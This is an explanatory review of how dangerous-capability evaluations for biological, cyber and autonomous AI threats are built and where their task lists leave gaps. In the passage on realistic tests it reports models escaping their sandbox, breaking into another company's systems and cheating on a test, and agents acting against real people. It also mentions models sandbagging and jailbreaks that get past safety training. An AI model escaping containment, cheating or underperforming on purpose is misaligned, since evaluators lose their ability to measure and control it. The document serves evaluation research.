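# How well biological, cyber and autonomy task lists cover real threats, and what failing them shows

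## Dangerous-capability task lists and the claims they support

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model can do something that would help to cause severe harm, such as coaching an untrained person through producing a pathogen or breaking into a company's network unaided. Nobody can test the harm itself, so evaluators write a finite set of tasks (a task list, or task suite), run the model on it, and infer from the scores what the model could do for an attacker or on its own. When the model fails, they may claim that it cannot cause or enable the harm in question (an inability claim).

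Testing models for dangerous capabilities is a recent practice. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, lists among its forerunners a scheme by Toby Shevlane and colleagues for evaluating extreme risks, and work by Mary Phuong and colleagues that turned the scheme into tests of hacking, self-proliferation and a model's reasoning about itself. Developers now publish such results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

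### Who tests, and what depends on the result

Developers test their own models, mostly through teams separate from the ones that build them, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had examined more than 30 leading systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as a partner. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House settled a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of American models.

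Developers also bring in outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They argue that better access would reduce false negatives, meaning tests that miss an ability the model has. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word.

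Companies use the results when making decisions about release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Much of the content of these frameworks consists of if-then commitments, which require the company to add stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold.

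OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI set two thresholds in each area, High for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for models that could open unprecedented new ones. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, a High rating in biology or cybersecurity brings security controls and, for public release, safeguards against misuse. Bengio and colleagues summarize the Critical threshold as requiring OpenAI to halt further development until its safeguards meet a higher standard.

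In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic went further by promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's later overhaul, describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has long sections on risk reports and their review by outsiders.

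Developers sometimes add safeguards before a dangerous ability is proven. In 2025 several did so because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's models began to reach High in biology in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Under a rule of this kind, a developer must add protections unless it can support the claim that its model lacks the dangerous ability. A weak task list can therefore allow a dangerous model to be released without them.

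### Threat models, attack paths and uplift

Whether an ability is dangerous depends on who has it and what else they need to cause harm. Evaluators therefore begin with a threat model, a description of who could cause a given harm, with what resources, and by which steps. *FUSE* treats a threat model as a precondition for defining a dangerous capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's skills, money, materials and contacts to a half-built ladder, to which a model can add rungs. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person without centrifuges or fissile material, but help with decisions about centrifuges could matter a good deal to a state that already runs a civilian nuclear programme.

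An attack path is a sequence of steps from the actor's starting point to the harm, and a threat model usually contains several. A criminal who wants a hospital's patient records might exploit a flaw in its software, buy a stolen password or deceive an employee. A bottleneck is a step hard enough to stop most attackers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of practical laboratory skill, which experts may believe keeps novices from making a biological weapon.

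"Elicitation" has two unrelated uses in this field. One is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing judgements from specialists, for example about which steps an attack needs and which of them are bottlenecks. These judgements are very important, but outsiders seldom check them. OpenAI consults external experts on its threat models, but an internal group approves the result, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no third-party validation.

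Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, additional training and computing budget. It matters because a motivated attacker will do the same. On one public set of software-engineering problems, AISI found that the best agent software from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the plain model in late 2024. Safety training can also hide abilities, because a released model may refuse a request that an attacker could get through with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat that training. Some developers therefore keep a version with fewer refusals purely for testing.

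Many attack steps are too dangerous or too expensive to test directly, so evaluators use proxy tasks. A proxy task is a safe or simplified stand-in, such as a harmless procedure that requires the same laboratory technique or a practice server with a planted flaw. Every proxy differs from the real step in some way, and the evaluator has to judge whether the difference matters.

Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with other available means. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should treat it as a core measurement, and they define harmful uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A model can recite a textbook on a dangerous subject and still give little uplift to anyone who owns the textbook. Uplift is also hard to convert into a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says that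 deciding what score amounts to a real lowering of a barrier is among the most difficult parts of an assessment. Under one common rule, if a novice with the model still performs well below expert level on a key step, the bottleneck probably remains. That rule assumes that attackers below expert level are not dangerous enough to worry about.

### The three domains

Most company frameworks address offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Among these weapons, biological ones have received much of the attention.

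**Biological weapons.** The main worry is that a model could give untrained people knowledge and hands-on advice. AISI's trends report found that models already outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, and were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. A model does not supply materials, equipment or manual skill, however. The risk also depends on who is using the model. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 candidates and recovered 16 viable ones. Because the work needed specialists, specially tuned models and extensive screening, it is poor evidence of what a lone novice could do, though it is better evidence about a well-equipped laboratory.

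**Offensive cyber operations.** An attacker has to find a weakness in a system, exploit it, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine. These steps can all happen on computers, so a test can come much closer to the real attack than in biology. AISI estimated in its trends report that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI put the doubling time at a few months. Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws and repair them.

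**Autonomous action** covers threats in which the model itself may be the actor. The relevant abilities include copying itself to other computers, acquiring money or computing power to keep running, and automating AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable systems. Success on AISI's simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. This domain differs from the others in that task writers have few past cases from which to learn the steps, and the danger may arise before release, inside the developer's own systems. Poorly resourced outsiders generally need access to the model before they can misuse it.

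### Kinds of test, from cheap to realistic

Question sets measure knowledge and take the fewest resources to run, since software can grade them and a developer can run a whole battery within days. AISI uses two private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions, and specialists average only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer judged safe to release, the developer may stop testing there. This comparison no longer works once the test is saturated, meaning that leading models all score too high for it to distinguish between them.

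A longer written task is closer to real-world use. AISI has models write full laboratory protocols and scores the protocols out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check whether the scores reflected how feasible they were.

Agent tasks give the model tools and let it act. The model works in an isolated computing environment, called a sandbox, and software called a scaffold connects it to a command line, a browser or other programs. A typical cyber task is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must exploit a planted weakness to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out many such steps as one operation, choosing its own route and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step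 attack simulations.

More realistic tests also carry more risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their sandbox, broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

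In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries instead of following a fixed task list. They look for harmful uses or ways around the safeguards, and adjust their approach as they learn about the model. This can reveal problems that no list contains, but the results are hard to reproduce. Bengio and colleagues report that they vary with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model.

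Trials with human participants measure uplift most directly, by comparing the success of people assigned to work with a model and people assigned to work without it. In one AISI study, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, a ratio of 4.7 would mean about 54% in the other group. But CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 that found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. The more alarming result came from testing whether people could write a protocol, a proxy that is easier to measure than whether they can carry out laboratory work.

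These trials are too expensive to repeat for every model. They are also imperfect simulations, because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Statistical noise can hide a real effect when the number of participants is modest. Developers therefore tend to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only when the cheap ones are inconclusive.

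### What a success shows and what a failure leaves open

Suppose a parent wants to know whether a small child can get at the medicine in the bathroom cabinet, so the parent puts a box of raisins behind the same kind of latch and watches. If the child opens the latch even once, the parent has the answer. The parent learns much less if the child gives up after ten minutes. The child may be unable to work the latch, or the test may have been poor because the child was tired, dislikes raisins or needed another ten minutes. The parent may also have tested the wrong thing, because there is a second bottle of medicine in a handbag on the hall floor, with no latch to protect it.

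Evaluators of AI models face the same asymmetry. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task puts a lower bound on a model's ability, although the model may not be able to do as much in a different setting. The success has to be genuine, because a model that stole the answers has shown a different ability from the one under test. A failure sets no upper bound, because it may reflect either a real limit of the model or a failure to draw the ability out. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, stresses the latter problem in its textbook. The evaluators may have written a bad prompt, withheld a useful tool or allowed too few attempts. The model may also have refused or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

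Failures are still useful evidence. Fifty failures under strong elicitation are better evidence than one failure under weak elicitation, and statistics can help estimate how much better. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that current practice readily produces evidence of what a model can do, but rarely rigorous evidence of what it cannot do at the rates that matter for policy. They treat the problem as a hypothesis test with a stated safety threshold and number of trials.

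But more trials do not help when the list leaves out the step that matters. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails tests of devising new biological threats, which experts had agreed was a bottleneck. That model might still help an attacker in a way nobody thought to test.

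## From a threat model to a list of attack steps

A task list can lack a step because nobody thought of it, or because somebody thought of it and took it out. Either can happen at several points between the threat model and the finished tests. A sensible order of work is:

1. Fix the decision that the results will inform and the claim that they must support.
2. Name the actor and the harm.
3. Break the attack into steps.
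4. Ask experts to add missing steps and rate all of them.
5. Merge duplicates.
6. Mark each step as necessary or merely helpful.
7. Choose which steps to test.

### The decision, the actor and the harm

Gekker, Segal and colleagues wrote *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) at Pattern Labs, a company that designs security tests for AI models. They start from whoever will use the results. In their running example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the next year and one jurisdiction, so if it has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to model an attack on one. They then narrow the attackers to insiders, developers who work at the facilities. Insiders can already program and know the place, so general coding skill and outside reconnaissance come off the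 list. They focus on lateral movement, the skill of getting from one machine on a network to others, and set the threshold at code that moves through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts.

Each of these choices shortens the list but also narrows the claim the results can support. If a model fails the tests, the official has evidence about insiders and lateral movement but almost none about a stranger who gets in with a stolen password. Writing the claim down before anyone sees a score makes it harder to broaden later. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold at this stage too, because a dispute over what counts as dangerous does more damage once the results are in.

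*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared companies' published cyber thresholds and found that they typically lack grounding in specific threat models. Magic, an AI coding company, was unusually specific. One of its thresholds describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. The version of Anthropic's policy in the comparison described kinds of cyberattack but did not specify an attacker, so anyone writing a task list for it would have had to choose one.

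Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes specifying six attributes of the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity specialists how likely a criminal group was to produce working malware with a model's help. The specialists noticed that such details were missing and asked how well the target was defended, how good the group was at using AI, and how long it had.

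### Breaking the attack into steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard tools that engineers in safety-critical industries use for this. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of causes. An event tree starts from a first event and works forwards through what might follow. Working backwards has an advantage for a task list, because the builder has to keep asking what else could have led to the same harm.

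Nobody can model every possible attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined types of attacker, target and method, then cut the combinations down to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to give real uplift. They excluded hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure as unrealistic, because hobbyists generally cannot do that. Such exclusions need care, because evaluators test for dangerous capabilities to find out whether AI has changed who can do what. The team partly dealt with this problem by pairing some scenarios, such as ransomware against small and large companies, to see whether AI would let the same attackers go after bigger targets.

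For the attack steps, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to final impact. They left out any tactic where failure would not clearly make the whole attack fail. Where they split a tactic into several techniques, they recorded how the techniques combine. Under AND, the attacker needs all of them to work. Under OR, the attacker can try them all and needs only one to work. Under CHOICE, the attacker also needs only one to work, but can try only one.

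Suppose two techniques each work half the time, independently of each other. The attacker succeeds 25% of the time under AND, 75% under OR and 50% under CHOICE. An attacker who cannot carry out one of the two is blocked only under AND. Evaluators who record that a technique failed, but not how it combines with others, cannot tell how much the failure lowers the attacker's chance of success.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for leaving tactics out makes their models omit steps that raise an attacker's chances but are not strictly required. A biological framework that appeared in the same month includes such steps and labels them.

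### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) set out to build a list for attacks with bacterial weapons. They had three complaints about earlier test sets, which were mostly large collections of separate questions.

One complaint was that such collections hide how the answers fit together. A model might fail 75% of the questions while the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one task. Ackerman and colleagues also imagine two models that are given 100 questions in ten groups of ten. The first gets four questions right in every group, for a total of 40. The second gets everything right in five groups and nothing right in the other five, for a total of 50. By total score, the second model looks slightly more dangerous. But if each group stood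 for a necessary step of one attack, the second model would leave the attacker without help at five steps.

Ackerman and colleagues also objected that earlier lists treated attackers as alike. A state weapons programme would ask about advanced techniques, while a small extremist cell would need help with the basics. They argued that unskilled actors deserve particular attention because they are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model and can still do substantial harm. They also thought the earlier lists focused too much on biology. An attacker also has to choose a target and avoid discovery, and these decisions interact with the technical ones.

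To build its own list, the team drafted an outline from the literature and its earlier work, then showed it to ten biosecurity experts, who looked for missing or misconceived parts. The experts' backgrounds included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction and university departments of medicine and public health. The resulting outline had 9 categories containing 27 elements. The same experts then wrote down what an attacker would have to do for each element, starting with those they knew best. After the team merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained.

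Specialists usually call such a structure a "biothreat chain". The team replaced "chain" with "schema" because the process often loops back on itself and attackers can take alternative routes. The published schema lists seven routes for one element alone. The choice of word affects how people interpret a failure, because a chain fails when one link breaks, while an attacker blocked on one of seven routes can still try the other six.

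The experts gave each task several tags. A necessity tag marked it as essential or as "preferred but not necessary", and context tags recorded whether it applied to every attack or only to certain agents, objectives or pathways. An evaluator can use both kinds of tag to judge how much a failure matters. An attacker who cannot do an essential task that applies to every attack cannot complete any pathway in the schema. If the essential task belongs to only one pathway, the attacker can take another. Failing a task that is not necessary does not stop an attacker, although a model that is good at it can still raise the attacker's chances.

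Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote queries, which are questions an attacker might ask to complete a task. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability with little or no technical background in biology, and the team included them to imitate untrained attackers. At least three people worked on each task, and five worked on each task where the expert panel had rated AI's potential to help as extensive. Together they wrote 2,991 queries, or about 26 per task. The team removed queries that a person could easily answer without AI, merged equivalent ones and set aside those about terrorism in general, which left 1,361. Later parts of the project turn these queries into prompts and test them.

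### Where the biothreat list may have gaps

People who start from someone else's outline tend to adjust it instead of asking what a new one would contain, which psychologists call anchoring. The ten experts gave extensive feedback, but it's unclear how much more they would have listed without a draft in front of them. Having each expert write a list alone before seeing the draft would be safer.

The instructions also deliberately excluded tasks that aren't specific to biological attacks, such as those that chemical or explosive attacks also need. The team did this because when many questions draw on one general skill, a single improvement in the model can look like many. But a real attacker also has to carry out the shared steps, and the team had itself complained that earlier lists neglected the non-biological side. It kept the general queries for possible use in other test sets, and a claim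 about the whole attack would need such a set alongside the biothreat list. Leaving out a shared step also loses a useful test if that step is a bottleneck.

Experts were also told to name tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years. This saves the team from rewriting the list whenever a new tool appears, but it also discourages experts from naming steps that a new technology has only just made possible, and AI may make the most difference to those steps. The framework does not yet cover models that work with autonomous laboratories or specialised biological design software. Because the framework is layered, the team can revise the tasks that a new technology affects and leave the others alone.

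As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody on the project had ever planned or carried out a biological attack. The participants reasoned from past cases and by deduction. People who have assessed such threats for governments may well know the history better than most attackers, but an attacker has stronger motives to look for something new. The team planned exercises in which people of different skill levels play attackers, and it recommends combining its tests with red-teaming. The team restricts the full task list to vetted users in case it serves as a blueprint, so outsiders have limited means of looking for gaps.

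This problem is worse in biology than in cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can base their judgements on decades of incident data, which Google DeepMind has used in choosing what to test. There have been almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks, so panels have to reason about events that have not happened. The paper recommends that panels include biological-weapons experts and biodefence practitioners as well as general biosecurity specialists.

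### Asking experts in a structured way

The best-known structured procedure is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963. Experts answer alone, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers over one or more further rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds. They explain that the procedure reduces pressure to conform or defer to high-status colleagues. Exchanging reasons also clears up disagreements that come only from misunderstood definitions.

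The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which the experts also talk to each other. In one version, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. After the discussion, they estimate again. The organisers then combine the final numbers mathematically, without pressing anyone to agree.

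Discussion can still bring people's views closer together, as in the malware pilot. Murray and colleagues invited 20 specialists. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misread what was asked. They split the participants into two groups and gave both the same materials, including a 25% estimate of the criminals' chance of success without AI. One group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard hacking puzzles would help them a lot. The other group gave lower estimates because they thought the puzzles were much tidier than real malware work.

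Answers converged within groups. On the fourth of the five puzzles, three members of the more worried group moved from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%. If the organisers had used only that group, they would have seen near-agreement and missed the main dispute. Some participants also felt pulled to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

The wording of a question can also change the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which two ways of describing advanced AI produced median forecasts more than 69 years apart. A panel asked "Which steps are hard?" will probably give a different list than if it were asked "Which steps would stop an untrained person?"

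Experts can also be wrong about how hard a step is. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices that found no significant benefit from AI. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The median virologist expected 40% of them to finish, and 30% of the novices with only the internet, of whom 6.6% did. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer. The comparison is noisy because it included only 17 virologists. Still, specialists may forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner, and a panel that forgets this will mark real bottlenecks as easy steps.

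But experts have underestimated the models themselves. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, yet OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A panel's opinion that AI cannot help with a step is therefore a poor reason not to test it.

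Panels vary greatly in size, and a large one does not guarantee agreement:

| Study | Panel | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, malware pilot | 7 of 20 invited answered every question | Chance that criminals produce malware, with a model that solves the hardest puzzles | 40–65% |
| Murray and colleagues, ransomware study | 9 of 43 approached | How AI changes ten factors in a ransomware attack | Much wider disagreement on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities |
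| Williams and colleagues | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | Annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 | Expert median 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on the troubleshooting test |
| Parry and colleagues | 77 forecasters | Risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 | Median 0.3%; middle half of answers from 0.005% to 1% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% (confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) |

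The middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected spans a factor of 200. The narrower interval from Saeri and colleagues describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual experts could disagree far more.

These panels estimated probabilities, whereas a list builder first needs ideas. Some of their lessons still apply, such as having people write alone first, running more than one group, and keeping the reasons along with the ratings. Finding enough people is difficult. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered human specialists the most valid source of judgement, but scarce, and were divided about using language models to simulate them. In the ransomware study, a language model playing five different experts gave probabilities that were on average within 6% of the human ones. Its estimates of quantities were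 up to 70% lower, and its answers varied less across the five roles than the human experts' answers did.

### Estimating the steps nobody named

Even a well-run panel will miss some steps, but a method called capture-recapture can estimate how many. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers apply the same method to inspections, treating each inspector's report as a catch and each defect as a fish. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that the total number of defects is probably high if many turn up in only one inspector's report, and probably low if several inspectors find the same ones.

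Suppose two panels work separately on the same threat model. Panel A lists 40 steps, panel B lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different steps. Panel B found 20 of panel A's 40 steps, or half. If panel B also found half of all the steps that exist, its 30 steps are half of the total, so about 60 exist and both panels missed about 10. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap, which here is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

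A version called Chapman's estimate adds one to each number before the calculation and subtracts one at the end. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies it to a software problem. For the panels, it gives 59.5 steps with a standard error of about five, so they could easily have missed almost nothing or nearly 20.

This method assumes that panel B is no more likely to name a step because panel A named it. Panels with shared training violate that assumption. Suppose there are 80 steps, of which 50 are familiar from standard courses and famous cases, and 30 would never occur to anyone with that training. Panel A names 40 of the familiar steps and panel B names 30. Since panel B has named 60% of the familiar steps, we would expect it to name 60% of panel A's 40 by chance, which is 24. The formula then gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, which is only the number of familiar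 steps. The panels have found 46 steps between them, so they appear to have missed four when they have missed 34.

For panels with similar backgrounds, then, the estimate is closer to a minimum. Simulated experts are an extreme case, because five characters played by one language model share all their training. Panels with contrasting specialities can make the estimate too high. If microbiologists and police officers each list mainly what they know best, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict.

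The organisers also have to decide when two differently worded steps are the same. In the original example, if they overlook five matches, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80. If they wrongly match five extra pairs, the estimate falls to 48. Even in software inspection, early users had no easy way to check how accurate their estimates were. Eick and colleagues, whose work started the practice, applied it to 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects.

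More lists give a better estimate, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* puts the minimum at four inspectors. With several lists, statisticians can also account for some items being harder to find and some people being better at finding them. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the available models by these two factors. In its worked example, six batches of software tests reveal 12 bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch, and the estimated total is 24.

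Whoever compiles the list should record who named each step before merging duplicates, because merging destroys the information about overlap. The experts also have to work separately. The ten biosecurity experts all started from the same draft, so overlap between their lists of elements would have shown little about what they had missed.

### Choosing what to test

No evaluator can run a laboratory trial for each of 117 tasks. Gekker and colleagues prioritize capabilities that act as bottlenecks, make up the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues did not ask experts about steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, because a model has little room to improve on that rate. This shortcut makes sense when the attacker is a person, but it is risky when the model acts alone, because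 a step that is trivial for a human may be hard for software.

To support an inability claim, an evaluator should look first at the essential steps shared by every known route, because a failure at any one of them blocks all of those routes. For a claim about uplift, the evaluator should also consider steps that are helpful but not essential.

One test per step is rarely enough. Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between tests, since a capable model can fail a test for incidental reasons and a weak one can pass by luck. They also recommend varying the details, such as using different types of flaw and different programming languages in tests for finding software flaws. They ask how many similar challenges a model would have to fail to show that it cannot find other flaws of that type, but do not give a number.

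When evaluators decide not to test a step, they should keep it on the list and record why. Coverage scores can then include untested steps, and readers of the claim can see whether the evaluators skipped a step because it was easy or too dangerous to test, or because they ran out of money.

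## Building and checking a biological task list

Nearly every biological test is a proxy, since evaluators cannot have a model help make a weapon and then check whether the weapon works. A careful builder of a task list records what each proxy leaves out.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a worked example. Its threat model is a small group with about $15,000, whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and want to make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluators in the example assume that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups, so they would worry about a model that could give PhD-level advice on those techniques in a form beginners could follow. They test for this with troubleshooting questions about virology experiments. They acknowledge that the questions do not specifically include pathogens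 with a history as weapons, but still consider the results informative.

Other stages need other stand-ins, and these leave out different things:

| Broad stage | Typical safe test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Experts grade a written plan | Whether anybody could carry out the plan |
| Acquisition | A written plan, or design work on a computer | Money, dealings with suppliers, and the risk of discovery |
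| Production | Troubleshooting questions, a simulated laboratory, or a harmless procedure in a real one | Manual skill (except in the real laboratory) and the effort of finding a laboratory |
| Release | Experts grade written answers | Trial and error in the real world |

### From 7,000 prompts to 1,010

The bacterial project had reached 1,361 questions that an attacker might ask. To turn these into a usable test set, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, used web-based prompt generation, red-teaming and existing test sets to gather more than 7,000 candidate prompts linked to their schema. They removed duplicates, checked whether the remaining prompts could reveal uplift, and applied general quality controls, which left 1,010 prompts.

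The uplift check removes prompts that a person could easily answer with ordinary search tools. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, give four reasons for keeping a prompt:

- The answer may not be on the web.
- The question is too complex for simple searches and needs further analysis.
- The information is probably available, but finding all of it could take hours.
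- A traditional search gives an inaccurate answer.

The check judges prompts one at a time, so it excludes easy questions even when quick answers to many of them would help an attacker. Someone with several hundred such questions would save a lot of time if a model answered them all in an afternoon and put the answers in order. Ackerman and colleagues accept that finding or combining information much faster than a search engine would itself be uplift, but a set without easy questions can miss much of it. The builder also has to repeat the check, because a prompt that a search engine can't answer this year will no longer measure uplift if somebody publishes a clear explanation next year.

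After writing prompts, a builder should check for gaps in what they cover. For *BioTIER* (2026), 15 specialists with PhDs wrote prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds of review. They then checked whether the set covered every theme, type of agent and kind of prompt, and wrote more to fill the gaps, bringing the total to 542. This kind of check finds gaps only in categories the team has already thought of.

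*BioTIER* measures refusals, with 398 prompts that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. A model that refuses all 398 may still know the answers, so a good score is evidence about its safeguards, not its ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer whose criterion for deployment is that the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. Meeting that criterion would not support a claim that the model is unable to answer them.

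### The pilot run

Ackerman and colleagues tried the 1,010 prompts on one leading model. They recommend testing a model both with and without its guardrails, but had access only to the guarded version, which refused 8.1% of the prompts. Specialists rated its answers to the rest from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public. The team counted how many answers scored at least 6, the threshold for a cautious evaluator, and how many scored at least 8, the threshold for a more tolerant one.

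| Rating | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Danger | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model was usually accurate but often left out steps that a person would need. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that it posed a relatively low risk and graded it B+ overall on the cautious thresholds and A− on the tolerant ones.

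However, low completeness on one answer does not mean an attacker is stuck, because they can ask a follow-up question. The overall grade also does not show how answers fit together, which was also true of totals in earlier lists. The 10% of answers above the cautious thresholds might be scattered across the schema, or they might together cover most of one route.

The team broke down the results by category and found no drastic differences, but the published percentages imply that some categories had few scored answers. These percentages are consistent with about 318 answers on production, 29 on operational security (avoiding discovery) and 18 on enhancing an attack, with some answers counted in more than one category. In a category of 18, one additional dangerous answer would change the score by almost six percentage points. The set still has little on some of the less biological parts of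 an attack.

One of the published measures also needs checking. As an upper bound on risk, the team counted answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete. On the cautious threshold, the published share of such answers is 47.6% overall but 76% to 94% in the nine categories. An overall share can't be lower than the share in every category, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

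*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the framework for concentrating on tasks, without an explicit scale for increasing danger or an account of misuse from the start to the finish of a project. Separate prompts cannot show whether a model could keep a confused beginner on track for weeks.

### From multiple choice to troubleshooting

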